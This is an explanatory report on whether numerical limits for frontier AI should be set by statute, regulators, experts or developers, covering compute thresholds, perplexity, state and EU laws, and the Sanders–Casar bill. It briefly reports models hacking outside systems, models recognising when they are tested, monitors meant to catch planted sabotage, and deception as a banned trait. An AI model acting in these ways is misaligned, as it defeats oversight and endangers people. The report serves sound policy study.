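# Statutory Numerical Limits versus Expert Guidance for Frontier AI Training and Deployment

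## Kinds of limit and who sets them

Governments, AI developers and campaigners disagree about whether to hold the most capable AI models below a fixed numerical limit, and about who should set it. A legislature could write the limit into a statute, a regulator could set it under statutory powers, an expert body could publish it as guidance, or each developer could choose its own. Several events in late 2026 made the choice urgent. On 29 September, six US companies signed a White House document of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits and commit not to cross them until they can monitor their models better. On 30 November, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI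 guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had disclosed a delay in the company's own training. New laws on frontier AI take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027.

### Frontier models and training compute

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, trained on a broad body of data, that can be adapted to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, uses "frontier model" in this sense. The definition is awkward in law because it is relative, and a company about to start a training run cannot check whether its model will be among the most capable. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that an undefined term would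 lead some companies to do more than the law requires and others to break it by accident. Lawmakers have mostly replaced the relative definition with a numerical threshold for training compute.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored with a movable decimal point. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

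The usual estimate multiplies three things:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes in training. The 6 comes from counting the work per parameter per token: about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters. Take a model with 5 × 10^11 parameters, or 500 billion, trained on 4 × 10^13 tokens, or 40 trillion:

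6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about 35 days to perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active ones.

The total also depends on what counts as training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that no agreed standard exists. Most estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. California's statute also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of adjusting a model after pretraining, and the EU's AI Act counts the computation that produces synthetic training data as well. These additions can put a model over a threshold. With 30 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, pretraining the model above takes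 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under a threshold of 10^26, but a reinforcement learning stage of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would raise the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

A model can be considered "frontier" in the ordinary sense without reaching a compute threshold. The frontier models that Bommasani and colleagues listed for March 2025 include Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. By the formula, a model of that size would need about 520 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, thirteen times as many as in the worked example.

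### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a finished model predicts text, regardless of the effort that went into making it. At each step in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An evaluator takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results over a long text that the developer kept out of training. This average is the cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is the exponential of this loss.

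Suppose the model gave the three correct tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss, which is the average of their negative natural logarithms, is about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. This is equivalent, on average, to choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0, though no one expects real text to be that predictable.

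Pachocki's post gives the logarithm of perplexity for several OpenAI models, measured on the company's internal code. It is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is customary, the perplexities are roughly 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Small differences on this scale correspond to large differences in capability. Pachocki expects further new capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

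A developer can calculate the compute of a planned training run before it begins, but can only forecast the model's perplexity until the model is at least partly trained and can be measured. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit on perplexity would set a minimum rather than a maximum, as a compute limit does.

### Caps, thresholds and waiting periods

The effect of a numerical limit depends on whether the rule makes it a cap or a threshold. If 10^26 FLOP were a cap, no one could lawfully train the 500-billion-parameter model in the example. If it were a threshold, the developer could train the model but would have extra duties, such as publishing a safety plan. People on both sides of the argument often speak of "compute limits" without saying which they mean.

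Pachocki proposes a conditional cap. Developers would not cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers would then move on to the next limit.

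A waiting period limits when a company may use a model, not how large the model may be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

Limits can also apply at different stages, with training limits governing whether a model is created and deployment limits governing what happens to it afterwards. California's statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a cap on deployment in this sense would not cover a company's in-house use of an unreleased model to write code or run experiments. Anthropic's waiting period does cover this kind of internal use.

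None of the compute thresholds that Ansari (2026) surveyed in *Beyond Training* attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model performs each time someone uses it. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a popular system's total inference compute can, over time, exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

### Who can fix the number

Whether a legislature or a regulator should set a limit is an old question in administrative law. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, passing a statute is slow and takes political effort, but it gives the number democratic legitimacy and better protection against challenge in court; an agency usually has more specialist knowledge, can write more detailed rules and can revise them more easily. The two often share the work. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 described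 dangerous models in general terms, told the Department of Commerce to write the technical definition, and set a placeholder of 10^26 operations until it did. A California bill of 2024, SB 1047, would have started from the same figure and let a state agency choose the compute number from 2027, but the governor vetoed it.

An expert or professional body can publish a number on its own authority. Such guidance is not binding by itself, but a law can give it some weight. Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel may send the European Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, and the Commission decides whether to classify it. In California, the largest developers must describe their approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. The statute does not name a standard, so it puts little pressure on developers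 to follow any particular one.

Developers also set numerical limits. By the time California legislated, the leading companies already had safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. The White House accord also relies on the companies' own commitments but adds outside checks. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

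### Rules and standards

A legislature can restrain dangerous models without setting a number. It could forbid "unreasonable risk" and let courts decide what that means. Legal theorists call the numerical version a rule and the open-ended version a standard, and the best-known economic account of the choice is Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules versus Standards*. Kaplow distinguishes the two by when the law's content is decided. Officials who set a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, decide in advance what people may do. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, a judge decides much of this afterwards by looking at what the driver did.

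A rule costs more to write than a standard, because someone has to do the research before any case arises. It costs less to apply, both for the official who enforces it and for the person trying to obey it. If a rule costs an extra amount W to write and saves an amount a each time someone applies it, it becomes the cheaper choice once the number of applications exceeds W/a. For example, if writing the rule costs an extra $10 million and each use saves $100,000, the break-even point is 100 uses. Rules are therefore better suited than standards to situations that come up often and resemble one another.

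Frontier AI fits this scheme badly. Only a handful of companies train such models, and each generation differs from the last, which on Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard. But applying the law includes the developer's own work to find out what it requires, which is easier with a numerical limit. A developer can do the multiplication above before buying any chips, whereas under an "unreasonable risk" standard it has to guess what a court will conclude years later. A standard whose meaning is settled only after harm occurs is also of limited use against catastrophes, unless the prospect of liability makes developers careful beforehand.

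Lawmakers have tried both rules and standards. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In 2026 the legislature repealed the article containing this standard and replaced it with duties to publish and report. The EU's AI Act combines a rule, its compute threshold, with a power for the Commission to classify models by judgement, using factors such as dataset size, benchmark results and number of users.

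### The numbers now in law

The American states saved drafting effort by borrowing an existing threshold. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked that order on taking office in 2025, so its 10^26 threshold has no federal force today, but three state laws still use it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes those laws as built on the same core template.

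| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | What follows from crossing | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | more than 10^25 FLOP | none | presumption of "high impact capabilities", with extra duties | in force |
| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | publishing and reporting | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | more than 10^26 operations | same | publishing, reporting and a filed disclosure statement | takes effect 1 January 2027 |
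| Illinois SB 315 | more than 10^26 operations | same | publishing, reporting and a yearly outside audit | takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | more than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | none | reporting to the federal government | revoked in 2025 |

The European figure is a tenth of the American one. The European Commission's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has high impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and classifies such a model as one "with systemic risk". The Commission can amend the number. In a question-and-answer page, the Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that training a model at that level cost tens of millions of euros as of early 2025.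 The model in the worked example, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, is twelve times the European threshold and a fifth above the American one.

California's act, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Anyone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun a run and intends to use that much, is a "frontier developer". All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a new model, must report critical safety incidents, and may not make false statements about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a safety framework, review the framework every year, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly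 send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

The revenue test puts a new company that has sold almost nothing in the lighter category, even if it has raised billions from investors and spent them on a record training run. New York's original bill would have covered such a company because it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the governor and legislative leaders agreed to replace this spending test with the $500 million revenue test. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

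Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when the governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's enrolled text repeats California's two numbers and adds a yearly audit by a third party with no financial interest in the developer.

Training a model with 10^27 or even 10^28 FLOP would not by itself break any of these laws. New York comes nearest to a prohibition. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers matters such as the company's name, addresses, owners and contact people, and a developer that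 meets both conditions faces no limit on the size of its models.

The state laws give some legal force to limits that developers set for themselves. Large developers must describe in their frameworks the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. In New York, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that promised to halt at some level of capability and did not would therefore risk a penalty. But it could change the promise beforehand, because all three statutes let a developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

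## The case for numbers fixed in law

No American or European law currently limits the size of the AI models a company may train. Supporters of a legal cap include Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies; the campaign group PauseAI; and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. The supporters' arguments rest on four premises: competition makes voluntary restraint unstable, officials can check compliance with a numerical limit before anyone is harmed, a law is harder for companies to loosen than their own policies, and elected bodies should make such a grave choice.

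### Competition between developers

A simple game shows why supporters of statutory limits distrust voluntary ones. Two companies each decide whether to stay below a limit or exceed it. If both stay below, each earns 3. If both exceed it, each earns 1, because they share the danger and neither gains a lead. If only one exceeds it, that company earns 4 and the other earns 0. Each company earns more by exceeding the limit whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both exceed it and earn 1, although both would prefer 3. A legal penalty greater than 1 makes staying below the limit the better choice in either case. Companies may therefore sincerely favour a limit that they cannot keep without a law.

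*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, cites the developers' own promises. Meta and OpenAI both wrote in 2025 that they would halt development if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The two sponsors complained in early September that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honour these promises.

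Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks and Pachocki's proposal for common limits have since weakened the complaint. The game's payoffs may also be wrong. A company that fears catastrophe might value exceeding the limit alone at 2 instead of 4, and it would then stay below the limit as long as it trusted its rival to do the same.

Supporters of statutory limits reply that AI companies do not trust one another to show restraint. Anthropic chose the length of its delay, and nobody outside the company could have extended it. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A law would give each company reason to expect restraint from the others, but so would a regulator's rule or a contract with heavy penalties.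 The argument from competition therefore supports an enforceable limit but does not settle who should choose the number.

### A line that officials can check in advance

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues for setting the limit in terms of training compute. AI lacks the long record of known failures that aviation regulators use to estimate risk, and tests for dangerous capabilities miss the dangers that nobody thought to test for. Compute is only an indirect guide to danger, but every developer of a frontier model needs it, and an official can compare the planned amount with the limit before the training run begins.

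Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, suggests that such a line might also mark a real change in what models can do. He estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10^25 FLOP of compute and thinks this may be the border between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. He compares the figure to the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium, where being above or below a certain quantity matters a great deal. But the compute figure has a weaker basis than a critical mass, which physicists can calculate. Aguirre infers his border from the abilities of one generation of models, and he expects nearly all capabilities to improve at least somewhat with more compute.

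The compute count is also an imprecise measure. Aguirre notes that a chip's performance can vary by a factor of ten or more depending on the precision of its arithmetic, so he standardises on 16-bit operations. He adds that a developer who starts from an existing model may need considerably less compute than one who starts from nothing. Better training methods also keep reducing the compute required, so Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the limit as methods improve. They accept an imprecise measure because it lets officials act before an uncontrollable model exists.

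### Commercial pressure on the limit

A developer can revise its own safety framework, but changing a statute takes a majority in the legislature. Some bills are written to keep such decisions with Congress. Senate bill S. 2938 covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Secretary of Energy could adopt a different definition only with congressional approval, according to Congress Docket. A stricter bill, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, would halt new data-centre projects for AI until Congress passed another law expressly ending the moratorium.

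Companies can lobby legislators too. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out in November that Anthropic had supported exactly one federal bill. The progressive news site Common Dreams describes that bill as an industry draft that would override certain state AI laws and narrow the government's power to block dangerous models. Supporters of statutory limits can answer that loosening them takes many votes and happens partly in public, while a company can loosen its own policy in a single meeting.

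A legal limit that is hard to raise is usually just as hard to lower when smaller models become dangerous. The argument for making the limit hard to raise supports only a one-way lock, in which a regulator could lower the limit on its own but only the legislature could raise it.

### Who should make the choice

Sanders's main argument is about legitimacy. In his office's announcement, he says that the public should determine humanity's future, not a handful of technology magnates. This premise is the hardest of the four to answer with technical evidence. Scientists can estimate how likely a model is to cause a disaster, but their training gives them no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear for faster medical research.

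A commentator in Blaze Media's *Bern notice* takes the dangers seriously but objects to creating a cabinet-level agency to decide which advanced models may proceed and which capabilities developers must remove. The writer fears that politicians would misuse this power. An elected government may also have little reason to set any limit if it believes, as President Trump told the United Nations in September, that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

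The sponsors' answer is for Congress to decide that a ban should exist and for the country's most knowledgeable scientists to develop the safety rules, according to Sanders's statement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This addresses the worry that politicians lack expertise. It does less to address politicisation, since the president would nominate the secretary who decides whether to follow the scientists' advice.

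### Proposals to cap compute

Aguirre proposes two hard limits with no end date, one on the total computation used to train a neural network and another on how fast the network runs. He derives the scale of the second from leaked figures for GPT-4. The model reportedly needed about 5.6 × 10^14 operations to produce a token, and keeping up with human thought takes about seven tokens a second:

(5.6 × 10^14) × 7 ≈ 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s

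The same model running at 10^18 FLOP/s would work about 250 times as fast as a person. A cap on training alone would not limit that speed. Aguirre also observes that the human brain, very roughly estimated at 10^16 FLOP/s, would perform about 10^25 operations in 30 years, close to his figure for GPT-4.

He does not regard the caps as a great sacrifice. He thinks people could get nearly all the benefits they want from models no more capable than those of 2024, and could pursue the rest later, slowly and collectively. He cites precedents of technologies that societies have declined to develop or stopped advancing, such as human cloning and advanced biological weapons. But he was writing in September 2024, when the most capable models were close to his proposed limit. Models have since produced groundbreaking results in mathematics, and a cap at the 2024 level would now mean giving up abilities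 that people already use.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement that would prohibit training runs in an upper band of compute and allow those in a lower band under monitoring. The monitored band addresses a weakness of any single cap, which is that a developer could train a model to just under the limit and continue the training elsewhere, giving inspectors no reason to look at either stage.

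Researchers at the same institute devised most of the enforcement tools in the "Compute Pause Button" that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. This is a global system for halting training runs above a set amount of compute. Its eleven mechanisms fall into three groups:

- **Technical controls** would build limits into the hardware, for example through tamper-proof caps on a chip's operations.
- **Traceability** would follow chips from factory to user, with a global registry and identity checks on buyers.
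- **Regulation** would restrict supply through export controls and production quotas.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcement to taxation. A tax code sets the rates, employers withhold tax before paying wages, and auditors later look for evasion. Similarly, governments would set a compute limit, chips and licences would block most violations in advance, and inspectors would examine supply chains and computing logs afterwards. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, especially the hardware changes, are not ready to use.

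One paper cites 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP/s for the capacity of a cluster as examples of figures in existing regulatory proposals. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over a day. The paper does not expect any fixed figure to last, so it suggests regularly convening an expert panel to revise the limit based on models' performance on a broad set of tests. If models once needed 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one reached it with a quarter of that, the panel could cut the limit to 2.5 × 10^24, and then lower it further as a safety margin because the tests are imprecise. A government that adopted this plan would set a legally binding limit and delegate revisions of the number to experts.

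### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, and only the pause contains a number.

The sponsors narrowed the ban before they introduced it. Sanders and Casar's early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The 23 September press release, reprinted by Orlando Advocate, refers instead to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable enough to disempower humanity.

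The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the text lists six such traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and bypassing restrictions to hack into computers.

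The House bill would pause work on "advanced" systems, generally defined as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy one they had not yet released. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach 10^25 operations in about three days, so the pause would stop many runs besides the record-breaking ones. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before deployment.

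The department would monitor frontier models throughout their existence and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets.

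Even a prohibition this severe leaves most of the measuring to experts. Before prosecutors could enforce the permanent ban, the department and its advisory board of AI experts would have to decide which domains count, which people to compare the system with, and which tests are conclusive. In Kaplow's terms, the permanent ban is closer to a standard than to a rule, because officials would determine much of its content only as they applied it.

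The ban therefore gives up the advantage of a limit that developers can check in advance. Reason argues that it would outlaw models already in use, since the sponsors say in their press release that current AI can automate research and hack into computers. The article also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with the research. The breadth is partly deliberate, as Casar has promised that the bill would immediately halt several dangerous capabilities. But the list of traits gives no figure for how much help with research counts as "greatly" accelerating it, which a developer facing prison for recklessness would want to know.

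A safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind gave statements supporting the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, which also described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Both versions of the bill remain in committee and will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems.

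### Slowing down or stopping

Many advocates of stricter rules would slow AI development without stopping it. Amodei's outline for federal legislation, for example, includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Sanders compares this approach to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told reporters that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

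Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, go further. They argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, and that official approval would let companies continue dangerous work while making it look respectable. The same argument counts against part of the Sanders–Casar bill, because the new department would also review models one at a time once the pause ended. A compute cap removes the need to judge how dangerous each model will become, though whoever chose the cap would still need some idea of how much compute is dangerous.

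Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes companies can build AI safely and that stopping would give up great benefits. He also says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first.

### China and the reach of national law

The most common objection to a domestic cap is the fear of losing to another country. In the game described earlier, a penalty under American law changes the payoffs only for companies subject to that law. If Chinese developers continued while American ones stopped, the United States would lose its lead and the world might get superintelligence anyway. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* makes this objection, arguing that China is not slowing down. Casar acknowledges that people inside and outside the technology industry have opposed a mandatory domestic pause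 without an international agreement.

The sponsors' bill would make it American policy to seek agreements banning superintelligence everywhere, and to use export controls and coordination with allies to prevent its development abroad. Sanders points to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan, a fierce anti-communist, negotiated with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the international regimes for nuclear and chemical weapons, and argue that governments can use the supply chain for advanced chips to detect and block forbidden training runs. Export controls could slow a rival while negotiations continued, but they would not give inspectors access to chips the rival already had.

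The bill's pause would take effect before any treaty existed, and a rival could use that time to catch up. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for confronting the danger but called for a more measured approach, and that he had earlier urged Trump and President Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal.

The interval matters less to people who expect superintelligence to escape its makers' control, because in their view a country gains nothing by being first to build a machine it cannot govern. Amodei is confident that developers can build AI safely, so he reaches the opposite conclusion, since a controllable superintelligence would give enormous power to whichever country had it first.

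## The case for limits set by experts and developers

People who would leave the limits to developers and outside experts don't want a legislature to set the first numerical limits, but they disagree about much else. OpenAI wants the leading companies to agree on common limits. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the first safety frameworks in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, sees company policies as prototypes for regulation. The Trump administration wants companies to police themselves instead of facing new rules.

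### What developers know

A developer can study a new model before anyone else knows it exists. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*. Before ordering such a pause, a regulator would probably have had to learn of any problem from the company. Choosing a limit also takes expertise in which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them.

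But a company can know about a danger and still not act on it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outsiders also struggle to check the companies' judgement. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) observed that developers had published thresholds for dangerous capabilities with little explanation of how they chose them.

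In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Karnofsky suggests that specialists in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity propose thresholds and tests. He also suggests that government AI safety institutes publish non-binding guidance more ambitious than AI companies' own policies.

### Guidance that can change in weeks

Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should treat risk management as they treat their products, releasing an early version and improving it. Thorough research on every threshold could take years, and the models would have changed by then. An expert body could revise its guidance between model releases.

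A company under commercial pressure can loosen a limit just as quickly. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic moved away from "hard commitments" when it rewrote its framework in February. Supporters of expert guidance can reply that a limit shared by several companies would be more stable because no single company could rewrite it, although any of them could still stop following it.

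### If-then commitments

A compute limit applies equally to two models of the same size, even if only one of them could help someone build a weapon. Karnofsky proposes if-then commitments instead. If a model has a certain capability, which he calls a tripwire, its developer must delay deployment or further development until certain safeguards are in place.

His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A developer whose model has this ability may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that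 terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

The direct test would be to recruit novices, give half of them the model, and count how many in each group produced a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so evaluators need substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen that is similarly difficult to work with. They can also have human experts advise novices by text message, note which steps the novices need help with, and turn the transcripts into questions for models.

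Written questions about biology and chemistry cost even less to run. Answering them is easier than guiding someone through building a weapon, so a model that fails probably can't do the latter, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon.

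A safety framework turns such commitments into limits on a company's conduct. According to the Carnegie Endowment piece, OpenAI's framework at the time rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. The company could deploy only models rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and could further develop only models rated high or below. Anthropic defined AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" but decided case by case which safeguards each one required.

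These frameworks let a developer release a more capable model if its safeguards are better, whereas a fixed compute cap makes no such allowance. People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can also accept the same commitment, because those who expect them next year expect the safeguards soon, and those who expect none for decades expect to pay for little beyond the tests until then.

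The company that must act when its model crosses a threshold also decides whether the model has crossed it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic gave this conflict of interest as one reason for revising its framework. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

Outside evaluators could reduce this problem, but they would not remove competitive pressure. Karnofsky accepts that early commitments may need an escape clause that releases a developer if a rival without such commitments is close to building a more capable model. If every developer had this clause, a single defector could release the rest. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he thinks the law should eventually restrain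 developers more than they would restrain themselves.

### Pachocki's common limit

A limit that every leading developer accepted would weaken the excuse that a rival had gone ahead, but the developers would need a common way to measure their models. In OpenAI's 22 November post, Pachocki argues for perplexity as that measure. He thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities, and later steps such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw them out. He also expects perplexity to remain informative for longer than benchmarks, because models had largely mastered the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4.

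His figures come from OpenAI's internal code. The third column below converts each figure, assuming natural logarithms, into the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the actual next token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
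| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | productive use of written reasoning |
| A later model, which he does not name | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | about 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% | further transformative abilities, not yet known |

He also associates models below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity. He leaves GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the series because their training data makes their skill at predicting code a poor measure of their general abilities.

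A large part of Pachocki's case for a limit is that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which figure. The next range starts at 0.70, only 0.06 below the model that produced the mathematical results. That step is smaller than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and developers may not be testing for whatever abilities appear in that range.

He expects progress to speed up as well. When OpenAI gave open mathematical problems to the 0.76 model, solutions arrived one after another, and he thinks discoveries about pretraining could conceivably come the same way as soon as 2027. He attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. He doubts that work on monitoring and on alignment, which aims to make models behave as people intend, could keep up if AI accelerated pretraining as much as it potentially can.

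Suppose the companies set the first limit at a log-perplexity of 0.70, an illustrative figure. Each would measure its model during training and stop before it fell below the limit. They could continue once they had reached the agreed milestone, such as a working successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Pachocki gives that example of a milestone because he expects the main current methods of auditing models to become less reliable, and models to recognise more often that developers are testing them. Before anyone uses models in the next range, he also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate them and how to challenge the arguments for their safety.

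The companies would have to define the milestone as precisely as the limit. They might define a successor as a monitor that catches nine out of ten planted attempts at sabotage, or as one that catches 999 out of 1,000, and that choice could determine how long the limit lasted. They would also need to supplement perplexity with other measurements, as Pachocki proposes, because companies test on different data and because written reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

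### What Altman and Brockman left open

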